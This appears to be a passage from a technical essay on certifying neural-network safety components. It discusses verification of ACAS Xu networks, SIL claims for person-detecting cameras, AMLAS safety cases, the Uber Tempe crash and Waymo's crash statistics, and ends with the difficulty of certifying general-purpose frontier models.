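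Each hidden unit of this kind can be on or off, so a network with 300 of them has up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 10⁹⁰. Practical tools eliminate most of these cases with bounds that are quick to compute, and split into separate cases only where necessary.

The best-known early example is ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers had stored its advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, and researchers trained 45 small networks to replace the table. Each network has 300 hidden units and takes five inputs, which describe the other aircraft's distance and direction and the speeds of both aircraft. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues presented a program called Reluplex and used it to prove several properties of these networks. One property was that the score for the "clear of conflict" advice stays below a fixed limit when the other aircraft is distant and much slower.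 They also found inputs that violated some other properties.

Tools have since advanced to much larger networks. The 2022 edition of an annual competition for such tools included an image classifier with 138 million parameters. A proof also generally becomes harder as the set of inputs grows, and some of the competition's tasks for that classifier let only a single pixel vary.

The ACAS Xu proofs are meaningful because the inputs are physical quantities, so a range of input values, such as every aircraft beyond a given distance and below a given speed, corresponds to a set of real encounters. If the sensors measure correctly, the proof holds for all of these encounters, however rare, and doesn't require knowing the operational profile. For a function of this kind, a proof could replace much of the testing and would come closer to the integrity of ordinary verified code than any statistical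 claim.

A picture has no such description. Suppose a tool proves that the factory network outputs "person" for every picture that differs from a given test picture by at most 2 brightness levels out of 255 in each pixel. That set is enormous, but almost all the pictures in it show the same person in the same place with a little noise. A thirtieth of a second later, the person has moved five centimetres. Pixels where the edge of a dark jacket now covers a white wall have changed by 150 levels or more, so the new picture is far outside the proved set.

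The developers would need a proof that covers every picture showing a person within two metres, but that set of pictures has no formal specification. If someone could write such a specification, it would itself be a person detector, and the factory could use it instead of the network.

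## Certificates and worked safety cases for learned components

An assessor who approves a neural network has to accept an argument specific to that machine, and the standards leave much of that argument unspecified. One company has announced a certificate for a learned detector. Several research groups have reported how far they got with their own detectors and what stopped them.

### Invanta's SIL 1 camera

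On 1 April 2025 the Czech company Invanta announced a SIL 1 certificate under EN 61508, the European edition of IEC 61508, for a camera sensor called NeuraSafe. Invanta's *Safer industry thanks to AI* (2025) calls it the world's first certified camera sensor of its kind. When the sensor detects a person in a danger zone, it stops the machine, keeps the machine from starting or warns the operator. The company's founder told the trade outlet Easy Engineering that its system consists of a camera, a computing unit with a neural network and an electronic module that communicates with the machine. The network therefore seems to make the stop decision itself.

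Customers have good reasons to want such a sensor. Technický týdeník, a Czech trade weekly, describes laser fences that stop production whenever a passing trolley or a drop of water triggers them. Technicians also bypass the locks on physical fences, and workers sometimes lock a gate without noticing a colleague inside. A camera that recognises people and watches the whole area could avoid all of these problems, and even a mediocre detector protects people better than a bypassed lock.

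The certificate does not support the weekly's conclusion that a workplace with the sensor can be considered truly safe. SIL 1 allows a function in constant use to fail dangerously almost once in 100,000 hours. Across 70 machines running day and night, that could mean one dangerous failure every two months.

Neither Invanta nor the weekly gives the certificate's number, the parts it covers or its conditions of use. The weekly attributes the certificate to TÜV, a name that several independent inspection companies share. Invanta mentions requests for outdoor installations with harsh light and bad weather, but doesn't say whether the certificate covers them.

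The most important missing detail is how the assessor treated the trained model. If the assessor relied on test results, the 3/λ formula requires 300,000 hours without a dangerous miss. Invanta had sold just over 70 of its older NeuraSmart sensors, which could accumulate those hours in about six months if they all ran the same version and somebody recorded every miss.

Alternatively, the assessor may have applied the ordinary software rules, which are least strict at SIL 1. Or the certificate may cover only the electronics, the self-tests and the conventional code, in which case each customer must check whether the network recognises people on site. The camera would carry the same label in each case, but a mechanic kneeling beside the machine would be protected to a different degree.

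### What a detailed certificate discloses

exida's *EC Type-Examination Certificate* (2026) shows what a buyer can normally learn. The certification company exida issued it in June 2026 for an ultrasonic sensor made by the Norwegian company Sonair. It names the hardware and software versions, the assessment reports and the safety manual, and sets a date for the next audit. The sensor has systematic capability SC 2 and performance level d, so it can serve in functions up to SIL 2.

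The certificate also breaks down the hardware failure rate. Out of 3,345 failures in a billion hours, 394 are safe, the sensor's own diagnostics detect 2,801 dangerous ones, and 150 dangerous ones remain undetected. The last figure gives the PFH:

150 ÷ 10⁹ hours = 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour

The sum leaves out the software, which exida covers through SC 2. If an assessor certified a learned detector in the same format, the buyer would see a failure rate for the circuits and a grade for the development process, but not how often the network misses people. That figure would have to come from the assessment report or the safety manual.

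Sonair's sensor also has an easier task than Invanta's. It must detect "persons, body parts or hazardous objects" above a certain size, so it does not need to distinguish a person from a trolley. An assessor can check it with objects of known size, without defining what a person looks like. exida's certificate does not mention any learned component.

A certificate for a learned detector would show that one assessor accepted the safety argument for a particular version in a particular use. A second assessor might reject the same argument, and the certificate would not cover a retrained network or a factory with dimmer lighting. Still, a buyer could compare the conditions in the safety manual with the planned installation, which is impossible when the maker publishes only the safety integrity level.

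### Learned detectors and certified hardware

No certificate at SIL 2 or performance level d for a learned person detector appears to be public as of December 2026. Vendors come close to claiming one in their advertising for many products, so buyers have to distinguish the level of the hardware from the level of the detection.

LUIS Technology's *World innovation* describes a camera for commercial vehicles and mobile machinry with a trained person detector that runs on "secure hardware". The camera also has a safety controller, a check for dirt on the lens and communication to ASIL B. These measures help if a message gets corrupted or the camera freezes. But if the network fails to recognise a pedestrian, the ASIL B link still transmits the wrong result.

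The same company's simpler camera received a certificate in March 2025 from BG BAU, the German accident insurer for the construction industry. LUIS Technology's *LUIS EDGE AI camera officially GS-certified* cites two sets of test principles for construction machines but no SIL. In *VISIONARY A-ASSIST*, the sensor maker SICK also gives no level for its learned people detector for outdoor vehicles.

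Other products have higher levels or a certificate but are not described as having a learned component. *SafetySight Iridio safety camera* (all about automation) describes a camera that looks for movement before a machine restarts. Its maker designed it for up to SIL 2, which is a weaker claim than certification. Sensory Robotics (2026) has a UL certificate for a system that measures distances with light and slows or stops a robot when someone approaches.

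| Product | Method of detection | Published level or certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Invanta NeuraSafe | Neural network | SIL 1 certificate announced |
| LUIS SAFE EDGE AI | Trained detector | ASIL B for communication only |
| LUIS EDGE AI | Trained detector | Construction machinery certificate, no SIL |
| SICK Visionary AI-Assist | Trained detector | None named |
| SafetySight Iridio | Movement in camera images | Designed for up to SIL 2 and performance level d |
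| Sensory Robotics SR-1 | Distance measurement | UL certificate, no level named |
| Sonair ADAR | Ultrasound | SIL 2 capable and performance level d |

An older approach to cameras avoids recognition. Bermuth and colleagues describe Veo FreeMove, a safety-certified system that uses several distance-measuring cameras, each with two sensors that can check each other. It separates the scene into background, robot and everything else, and treats anything large and unknown as a possible person. As a result, it cannot tell a hand from a head, or allow one to come closer than the other.

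European law may lead to more certificates for learned detectors. A contributor from Pilz, which makes safety controls, told Computer&Automation that the EU Machinery Regulation requires a conformity assessment when AI is used for functional safety, and that safety-relevant AI counts as high-risk machinery. This is close to the broad reading of "self-evolving behaviour" in the regulation, under which the phrase also covers frozen networks.

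### A detector that missed a quarter of the people

A year after Invanta's announcement, Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues (2026) at the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems in Munich wrote that technical and legislative challenges still prevent the use of AI in safety-critical environments. Their paper, *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments*, describes their own attempt, in which a robot arm must stop when a person comes near but keep working when a driverless transport vehicle passes. Three ceiling cameras monitor the area. The researchers followed ISO/PAS 8800 during development because they found no comparable standard for factories.

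They set performance level b as the target, which requires fewer than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour. This is also the upper limit for SIL 1, so they were aiming at about the same level as Invanta. The network missed 1,897 (25%) of the 7,532 labelled people in their 2,520-frame test set. They had deliberately included hard cases, such as people partly hidden or fully covered, so the miss rate in ordinary work would probably be lower.

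To reach the target, they proposed combining successive frames. If the network misses a person in 25.2% of frames and the misses are independent, it misses the same person nine times in a row with a probability of

0.252⁹ ≈ 0.000004

which is below 0.00001. Kurzidem and colleagues conclude that nine frames would satisfy the requirement, provided that the frames are statistically independent.

The calculation also mixes units, since 0.000004 is the probability for one group of nine frames and the limit of 10⁻⁵ is per hour. Comparing them requires knowing how many groups matter in an hour. If each visit to the robot presents one critical group, nine frames are enough for up to two visits an hour. At ten visits an hour, the permitted probability per visit falls to one in a million, so the system needs 11 frames.

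In this use case, however, people work beside the robot and may stay for a long time. A camera taking 30 frames a second produces 12,000 separate groups of nine in an hour. Even if its misses were independent, the network would miss someone in all nine frames of a group about once in 20 hours. The danger depends on the restart rule. If the robot resumes as soon as nine frames look empty, the person may be within its reach. If a worker has to press a button outside the area first, most of these misses do no harm.

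The independence assumption fails in any case, as the researchers' own findings show. They found that the network handles three kinds of situation badly: people hidden behind something they carry, people in unusual poses such as tying a shoe, and people with an unexpected appearance, such as someone in a fire protection suit. Suppose that 1 visitor in 100 wears such a suit and the network never detects anyone wearing one. At ten visits an hour, it would miss someone every ten hours on average, which is 10,000 times the permitted rate, and checking more frames would not lower that rate.

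Kurzidem and colleagues recognise this and plan further rounds of improvement. They chose a conventional motion detector as a backup for unusual poses. The detector should help with a worker who bends down to tie a shoe, but a worker who has collapsed lies in an unusual pose and does not move, so both methods can fail at once. Waiting for more frames also gives a person time to come closer. In the 0.3 seconds that nine frames take, a person walking towards the machine at the researchers' assumed limit of 1.6 metres a second covers 48 centimetres.

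Their general conclusion conflicts with Invanta's announcement, because Invanta is selling something they describe as blocked. The evidence isn't enough to tell who is right. The Fraunhofer test set was harder than ordinary factory work, and the researchers were still adapting their network, a publicly available kind of detector. Invanta may have a better network, an easier site or a certificate with a narrower scope. The researchers at least published the cases their detector missed, so outsiders can see which people it endangers.

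### A gate that recognises faces

*Functional safety approval of an AI-based person-detecting safety product* (Ericsson Klein and Alverstedt Karlsson, 2026), a Swedish thesis done with the research institute RISE, applies the machinery standards to a different function. A camera controls a gate in front of a rotating machine. When the camera recognises an authorised worker, the gate opens and the machine switches to a low-energy mode. The dangerous failure is opening the gate to an unauthorised person.

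Their risk analysis requires performance level d where an untrained person could reach the moving machine. They then assign the recognition function only level c, after rating the risk again with the fence and the camera-controlled gate in place. This is circular, because the second rating already relies on the function whose level it is meant to set. Level c covers the stricter part of the SIL 1 band, from 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour.

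They expect about ten uses a year and allow the network to accept at most 1% of unauthorised people. If all ten attempts came from strangers, the permitted error rate would be

10 × 0.01 ÷ 8,760 hours ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ per hour

nearly four times the limit for level c. With no more than two such attempts a year, the function would stay within it. The claim therefore depends on how often strangers try the gate, which a camera's accuracy cannot reveal.

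The network's best versions reached about 97% accuracy. The 1,800 pictures either showed one of three people, including the two authors, or belonged to a fourth class of backgrounds, objects and noise. The test therefore barely covered the dangerous error, mistaking an unfamiliar face for an authorised one. Only about 30 of the test pictures belonged to the fourth class. Even if the network classified all 30 correctly, the upper limit on its error rate for that class would be about 10%. Lowering that limit to the 1% target would take about 300 pictures, all classified correctly.

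Ericsson Klein and Alverstedt Karlsson point out that their network has to divide its confidence among the classes it was trained on, so it may label a stranger as a colleague with high confidence. The control logic opens the gate only at 95% confidence or more, which doesn't help if the confidence is wrong. They also measured how preparing the pictures affected accuracy, which was about 97% with cropped colour pictures and 86% with cropped grey ones.

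The paper describes the system as a conceptual demonstration, not a certifiable product. It lists as limitations the small data set, the lack of an independent test, and the absence of redundancy and fault diagnosis. The paper shares the Fraunhofer group's view that following the steps of a standard can expose the gaps in a learned component without closing them.

### The six stages of AMLAS

The thesis sets out its safety argument in goal structuring notation, a diagram that connects a claim to the context, assumptions and evidence on which it rests. Richard Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York use the same notation in AMLAS, a method they published in 2021 for building a safety case for a learned component. (The name stands for Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems.) It has six stages, shown here for the factory camera:

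| Stage | What the developers do | Example for the factory camera |
|---|---|---|
| Assurance scoping | Describe the system, its surroundings and the component's part in safety | The network must detect anyone within two metres of the blade |
| Safety requirements | Turn that task into requirements that someone can test on the model | It may miss at most 11 people in 10,000, in any of the usual poses |
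| Data management | Specify, collect and check the data | The pictures include people who kneel or carry boxes |
| Model learning | Choose, train and internally test a model | The developers compare several networks and justify their choice |
| Model verification | Test the finished model on data that its developers have not used | A separate team stages 2,700 entries |
| Model deployment | Integrate the model and test the complete system | The blade stops in time with the real switch and brake |

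At every stage the developers produce evidence and use it to fill in an argument template. Together the six arguments support the claim that the component meets its safety requirements in the stated surroundings. If a stage fails, the developers return to an earlier one. For example, if the network misses people in dark jackets during the staged entries, the developers may need new pictures, a different network or a tighter limit on where the camera may be used.

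Separating the data is one of the method's most useful rules, because developers who see the final test pictures can tune the network to them, even without meaning to. The Swedish thesis took its training and test pictures from the same collection, made with the same camera in similar rooms, and acknowledges that this may have inflated the accuracy.

AMLAS has no integrity levels and sets no error rates. The error rate in its second stage comes from the hazard analysis, which the method takes as its starting point. If that rate is wrong, the developers can complete all six stages correctly and still produce an unsafe camera.

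A tidy argument can also contain a bad assumption. The Swedish thesis assumes that nobody tries to manipulate the system while it is in use. This leaves out the obvious attack on a gate meant to keep people out, which is to hold up a photograph of an authorised colleague. The diagram makes such an assumption easy to find, but someone still has to challenge it.

### From a missed stop sign to a test threshold

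Hawkins works through a similar argument in the BSI example from January 2025, which applies ISO/PAS 8800 to a car's road-sign detector. The example starts with a hazard analysis of the vehicle, which sets how many stop signs the car may miss in 1,000 miles of driving. Engineers divide this by the number of signs the car is likely to meet over that distance to get the permitted probability of missing any one sign.

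The car has many chances to see each sign, because the camera delivers a stream of frames. The engineers therefore decide how many detections the car needs before it acts, and how far away the sign may be when it does. From these considerations come three requirements for the network:

- It must detect a stop sign in the correct place in 95% of the frames where one is within 80 metres on the car's planned path.
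- It must not report a stop sign where there is none "with a probability > 99% per frame".
- It must place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

The 80-metre detection distance depends on the car's speed and braking. If the car takes one second to confirm the sign and then brakes gently, at 3 metres per second squared, it can stop within 80 metres from about 69 kilometres an hour. On a faster road or a slippery surface, the network would have to recognise the sign from farther away, when it appears smaller in the picture.

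The 95% is harder to connect with the original limit. Suppose the car may miss one stop sign in 1,000 miles and passes 500 in that distance, so it may miss 1 in 500. As with pedestrians, a network can meet the 95% while missing 1 sign in 20 in every frame where that sign appears, and the car would then overlook 25 signs in 1,000 miles. A test that counts signs would show whether the car stays within the limit. It would be enough to pass 1,500 signs, which would take 3,000 miles, without completely missing one.

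The second requirement could mean either that false detections must not occur in more than 1% of frames or that the network must never report a nonexistent sign with more than 99% confidence. The first meaning would still allow more than 1,000 false detections an hour, which the car's other functions would have to filter out. The second would allow any number of false detections at 98% confidence. Testers need to know which is meant before they can write a pass criterion.

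The third requirement prevents the car from obeying a sign meant for other traffic, such as one on a motorway exit. An error of 1.2 metres is less than half the width of a typical lane, so the sign should remain on the correct side of the road.

In the last step, Hawkins turns the requirement on frames into a minimum mean average precision. Kurzidem and colleagues reject this measure for safety because it can hide dangerous errors. For example, if a detector scores 0.98 on each of nine types of sign but only 0.70 on stop signs, its mean is still 0.95. The developers could avoid this by setting a separate threshold for stop signs and counting missed stop signs directly.

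The example also contains one protection for the network, a routine that can reject overly dark or noisy pictures and put the car into a safe state. The network's requirements then apply only to the pictures that pass, and the developers have to show that the routine rejects the right ones.

### SMIRK, a complete case in a simulator

In 2022, Markus Borg and colleagues in Sweden followed all six stages of AMLAS to produce a full safety case for SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency braking system. When the radar detects an object ahead, a neural network uses the camera image to classify it as a pedestrian or not. A second network compares the image with the training data and can block the braking if the image is too unfamiliar. They published both the software and the safety case for anyone to examine and reuse.

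The blocking prevents the car from braking hard for something that isn't there, which could cause a rear-end collision, but it also prevents braking when an unfamiliar image does contain a pedestrian. A moving car has no response that is safe in every situation, unlike the factory camera, which can stop the blade when an image is unfamiliar.

SMIRK runs only in a simulator, and its operational design domain is deliberately minimal. The published safety case therefore supports a claim about simulated pedestrians in a few simple conditions and gives no evidence about real roads. It is still valuable because outsiders can inspect every requirement, data set and result. They cannot inspect the safety argument for Invanta's camera, which protects real workers.

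### Aviation stops at level C

Aircraft engineers assign software a design assurance level, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would have no effect on safety. In guidance published in March 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) said it expected to exclude learned components from levels A and B for now, and to revisit this limit as experience grew.

That leaves level C as the highest, for failures that EASA classes as major, such as those that significantly increase the crew's workload. For large aeroplanes, a major failure may occur about once in 100,000 flight hours, compared with once in a billion for a catastrophic one. Level C describes how strictly engineers must develop the software, and there is no official conversion between these levels and SILs. Even so, the figure for major failures equals the upper limit for SIL 1, so EASA has so far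 stopped at roughly the same level that Invanta claims and the Fraunhofer group attempted.

EASA also advised against lowering the assurance level of items inside a learned component, so applicants should not rely on the kind of splitting that ASIL decomposition permits in cars.

The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE have been writing a joint process standard for machine learning in aviation, ARP6983/ED-324, which was still a draft in 2025. Without a finished standard, an applicant has to agree with EASA case by case on what evidence to provide, much as the maker of a factory camera has to agree on it with an assessor.

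### Rail aims higher on paper

Peleska and colleagues designed an obstacle detector for freight trains to reach SIL 3, where the limit on the rate of dangerous failures is a hundred times lower than at SIL 1.

Bermuth and colleagues also mention safe.trAIn, a German project that uses a driverless regional train as its example. Such projects can produce safety arguments for an assessor to examine. The calculation for the freight train assumes that six channels fail independently, but Peleska and colleagues have not published a count of the obstacles that several channels missed together. The calculation therefore does not show that an assessor would accept such a safety argument.

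## What accident and fleet records can establish

Safety cases and calculations predict how a learned component will behave. Some learned systems have already driven for millions of hours among people, and engineers can also use that experience as evidence if it meets certain conditions.

### The proven-in-use route

Part 2 of IEC 61508 has a clause on "proven in use" elements, whose past operation can support an integrity claim. Schäbe and Braband (2015), in *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments*, describe two typical cases, in which a company wants to put an off-the-shelf product into a safety function or use a product at a higher level than it was certified for. This kind of argument looks attractive for neural networks because, as Ladkin notes, the techniques in IEC 61508 do not handle software whose internal workings nobody can analyse. Analog Devices lists similar provisions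 for process plants ("prior use") and aircraft electronics ("relevant service experience").

The main conditions for this route are an unchanged item, a comparable environment, reliable recording of failures and enough hours of operation. Suppose the maker of the factory camera has sold it to many sites and retrains the network every month.

The retrained network fails the first condition because, according to Morikawa and Matsubara, both the compiled program and the processor chip must be exactly the same as before. The chip matters because, as Schäbe and Braband put it, "software does not fail, only physical systems can fail", so the record applies to the program and the hardware together.

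Developers often retrain a network because the camera's surroundings have changed. *The missing link* (2021), a paper on safety cases for automated driving, explains that developers retrain when they find useful new examples or when operating conditions shift. If conditions have shifted, the maker cannot keep the old record valid by leaving the network unchanged, because the record comes from conditions that no longer exist.

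The system for reporting failures can stay in place after retraining. It is weak for a camera even before retraining, because the log may contain only an empty scene when the camera misses a person.

The count of failure-free hours restarts with each new version. Morikawa and Matsubara mention a year or more of use as an example of what IEC 61508 requires, and no version would run that long. Even without that requirement, a version that runs for one month (730 hours) would need about 4,100 cameras running continuously to accumulate the 3 million failure-free hours for SIL 2. Under the stricter figures in Annex D of Part 7, it would need 41,000. According to Genorma's *IEC 61508-7 ED3*, the third edition revises that annex with new wording, explanations and examples, and voting on the edition closed on 13 November 2026.

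### What remains after an update

The maker does not have to write a new safety case every month. *The missing link* derives the claims from the task, so retraining affects only the measured error limits, and developers can reuse the test sets. *Facilitating Change Implementation for Continuous ML-Safety Assurance* (Cheng, Doan and colleagues, 2022) turns each piece of evidence into a number or a logical formula, so that a software query can highlight the evidence a change has made invalid. Such a query could flag the old operating hours but could not replace them.

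*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) calls for regression tests to show that a retrained model performs as well as its predecessor. The strength of that evidence depends on the number of entries tested. If the old camera's record supports a claim of 1 miss in a million entries, and the new version misses none in a test of 3,000, the developers know only that the new version probably misses fewer than 1 in 1,000.

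### The death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a modified Volvo that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group was testing struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data. The car was travelling at about 44 mph when it first detected her, about 107 metres ahead.

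| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
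| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The software predicted an object's path from its class and its earlier positions. Each time the class changed, it discarded those positions and so lost the evidence that she was crossing. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle would follow its lane and that an unknown object would stay still. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and even for pedestrians the design did not include crossing the road away from a crosswalk as a possible goal.

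When the software detected the emergency, it suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay to prevent hard braking after false alarms and to let the human operator take over, but the car gave no alert when the delay began. When the delay ended, the car could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limits, so it sounded an alert and planned only a gradual slowdown. The operator turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact.

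Volvo's emergency braking could have helped, but Uber's system switched it off during automated driving because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brake controller could not resolve conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. Its system avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed ideal sensors.

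The operator had been streaming a television show and looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving. The NTSB named this failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It traced several contributing causes to Uber's poor safety culture. Uber's self-driving group had no safety division, dedicated safety manager or formal safety plan. It had cut the crew from two operators to one a few months earlier, and it rarely checked the cabin videos.

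Uber's fleet had driven this 11.2-mile route about 50,000 times. By the 3/n bound, that many trips without a death show only that the death rate is probably below one per 190,000 miles. American drivers average about one death per 92 million miles, so the record would have to be nearly 500 times longer to show a rate that low.

A supervised fleet's crash record also measures the software and its operators together, not the software alone. Operators told investigators that they routinely encountered people crossing away from crosswalks. When an attentive operator braked for one of them, the event left no trace in the crash record, even if the software would have hit the person. None of the group's 37 earlier crashes and incidents involved a test car hitting a pedestrian.

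### How the two standards would classify the causes

The car reported no sensor or system failure during the trip, so nothing suggests a random hardware failure. The other causes are harder to classify:

| Cause | Functional safety (ISO 26262) | SOTIF (ISO 21448) |
|---|---|---|
| The classification kept changing | Largely outside its scope, since nothing had broken | Performance insufficiency, triggered by a person pushing a bicycle across the road at night |
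| The software discarded earlier positions and did not expect people to cross there | A systematic fault only if it departed from the design intent | Insufficiency of specification |
| The software delayed emergency braking | The same | Insufficiency of specification |
| Uber's system switched off the factory braking | A change to a safety measure, which needs its own analysis | A missing safeguard against known insufficiencies |
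| The operator watched a phone | An overestimate of controllability | Foreseeable misuse |

SOTIF fits most of the technical causes better, because Uber's software had both kinds of functional insufficiency. IEC 61508's broader definition of a systematic failure also fits, because every car with this software had the same weakness and only a design change could remove it. Uber made such changes, and in its simulation of the crash the revised software recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time.

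Neither label covers Uber's lack of a safety manager, although ISO 26262 requires a safety culture. Jaywalking was a known scenario, since Uber trained its operators to expect it. The company needed someone with the authority to ask what the software would do when an operator looked away.

### 271 million driverless miles

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has the largest current record of driving without a human at the wheel, with 271.3 million miles in five American metropolitan areas up to June 2026. It compares this record with that of all human-driven passenger vehicles in the same areas and on the same types of road, excluding freeways. In the comparison, Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its own cars drive most and counts crashes regardless of fault.

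| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |

The reduction varies with the type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with the 404 that human drivers would have had over the same distance. For pedestrians the figures are 7 and 93, but for front-to-rear crashes they are 88 and 169.

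The serious-crash figure is based on about three crashes. Waymo calculates its 95% confidence intervals with an exact Poisson method, which treats crashes as independent and their rate as constant. For three crashes, the interval is roughly 0.002 to 0.032 per million miles, and its upper end is less than a sixth of the human rate. Waymo marks a crash as "unknown" in this category if it cannot obtain the police report in time, so the count may rise, but with five crashes the reduction would still be about 91%.

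Earlier studies had similar results. According to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*, Kusano and colleagues (2025) found, in a peer-reviewed analysis of 56.7 million Waymo miles, 85% fewer suspected serious injuries and 92% fewer pedestrian crashes than with human drivers. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which is independent of Waymo, counted 64 crashes serious enough for a police report in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers.

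### From miles to SIL bands

At an assumed average of 25 mph, 271.3 million miles take about 10.9 million hours. The rates below are point estimates, and the levels are simply the bands in which those numbers fall:

| Crash type | Waymo, per hour | Human drivers, per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 2.8 × 10⁻⁷ (SIL 2) | 5.3 × 10⁻⁶ (SIL 1) |
| Injury crash with a pedestrian | 6.5 × 10⁻⁷ (SIL 2) | 8.6 × 10⁻⁶ (SIL 1) |
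| Any reported injury | 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ (below SIL 1) | 9.4 × 10⁻⁵ (below SIL 1) |

These figures don't show that the car's pedestrian detector has a SIL 2 failure rate, because most misses harm nobody. In the earlier SOTIF example, 1 missed pedestrian in 200 led to a collision. If that ratio applied here and misses caused all seven pedestrian crashes, the cars would have missed about 1,400 pedestrians, or 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ per hour, which is more than ten times the upper limit for SIL 1.

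On the other hand, many crashes have nothing to do with the detector. Understanding AI reviewed 45 of Waymo's most serious crashes, and the one arguably most clearly Waymo's fault happened because a wheel came off. So the detector's failure rate could be well above or well below the crash rate, and engineers would have to count its misses separately.

### Is the comparison fair?

The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so a self-driving car could beat it and still be worse than a careful driver. Waymo replies that it is measuring the effect on roads as they are now, and that nobody has good data on how many miles sober drivers cover. This is a reasonable answer for a city deciding whether to allow the service, but it does not support a claim about careful drivers.

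Human drivers also use older cars on average than Waymo does. In a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, Waymo's cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven vehicles overall and 90% fewer than human-driven models from 2018 to 2021, so the age of the cars explains little of the difference.

Another objection is that Waymo's adjustment for unreported crashes may be wrong for particular cities. Waymo raises the human rate for injury crashes because, nationally, about 32% of them are never reported to the police. Without the adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles and Waymo's reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%. Critics can also point out that an empty robotaxi has no occupants to injure. Waymo answers that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that its reduction in airbag crashes is similar.

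These objections change the size of the benefit but are unlikely to eliminate it. According to analysts cited in Quartz (2026), a more basic limitation is that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. The five areas also get little or no snow. Across them, Waymo's injury rate varies only from 0.52 to 0.86 per million miles, while the human rate varies from 1.95 to 6.71. This is some evidence that the performance carries over to similar cities, but not evidence that it carries over to icy roads.

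### The next software release

Waymo combines the miles from all its software and hardware releases. It argues that researchers do the same for features such as automatic emergency braking, even across manufacturers, and that splitting the miles by release would make the statistics less certain. Both points are fair for estimating the average benefit so far, but the combined record fails the first condition for a proven-in-use claim because it covers many different items.

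Waymo has reported driving more than 4 million miles a week. If the whole fleet received a new release at once, about 14 million miles without a serious crash, or less than four weeks of driving, would show with 95% confidence that the release was safer than human drivers. Showing with the same confidence that it was no worse than the previous average would take about 271 million miles without a serious crash, or 68 weeks.

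Waymo's overall rate of serious crashes could hide a bad release. Suppose a new version had ten times the old rate. In its first 16 million miles, it would cause about two serious crashes, and the overall rate would still be about 92% below the human rate.

Before approving a new release, Waymo tests it against acceptance criteria rather than using the crash record. It says that a separate safety case must establish whether the system is safe enough. The field record then serves as a check on that process. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) gives field evidence a similar role, since breaches of safety performance indicators can prompt developers to revise the safety argument. A few unexpected failures can disprove a claim long before the fleet has driven far enough to confirm it.

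### Events the fleet has not met

Waymo does not publish a separate figure for deaths, because its cars have not driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison. Its total mileage is close to the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated a fleet would need to show that it matches the national death rate, but their figure applies only if nobody dies and the software stays the same over that distance.

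The record provides even less evidence about any single rare danger. If a situation occurs once in a billion miles, there is a 76% chance that the fleet has not met it yet. Such situations matter less if there are many kinds and each affects one car at a time, because the fleet then meets some of them regularly and its average crash rate includes their effects. But an earthquake or a citywide power cut could put hundreds of cars in the same unfamiliar conditions at once. The Poisson intervals do not allow for this, since they treat every crash as independent.

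## What follows for certifying frontier models

A robotaxi performs one task on streets that its maker has mapped, but frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, may review a contract for one user and debug a program for another. Companies also run them as agents, which use software tools to carry out long tasks with little supervision. To support a SIL claim for such a model, its developer would need a defined safety function, a bounded operating domain, a stable operational profile, failures that are independent of one another, and a model that stays unchanged. All five are harder to obtain than for the factory camera.

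### A model without a defined job

Unlike the factory camera, a general-purpose model has no single hazardous event to protect against. When it refuses to explain how to make a poison, it acts as protective equipment against a danger it would itself have created. The same parameters produce the refusal and the instructions, so an assessor cannot count the refusal as an independent safeguard.

Dangerous failures are also hard to define. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) estimates failures in service by multiplying the number of queries by a failure probability measured from each model's 9,000 answers to 90 prompts. The ratio between two models' failure rates changes with the definition of failure, because the broader definitions also count problems such as missing refusals or gibberish. A buyer therefore can't say how much safer one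 model is than another without first agreeing on what counts as a failure.

Khlaaf argues that nobody can assess the risk of a general-purpose model without a stated operating domain, because the model has too many applications, each with its own risks. Aviation authorities approve a particular aircraft design against specific airworthiness requirements, and have no procedure for certifying a generic vehicle for every purpose. Khlaaf therefore proposes borrowing the operational design domain from automated driving and assessing risk separately for each intended use.

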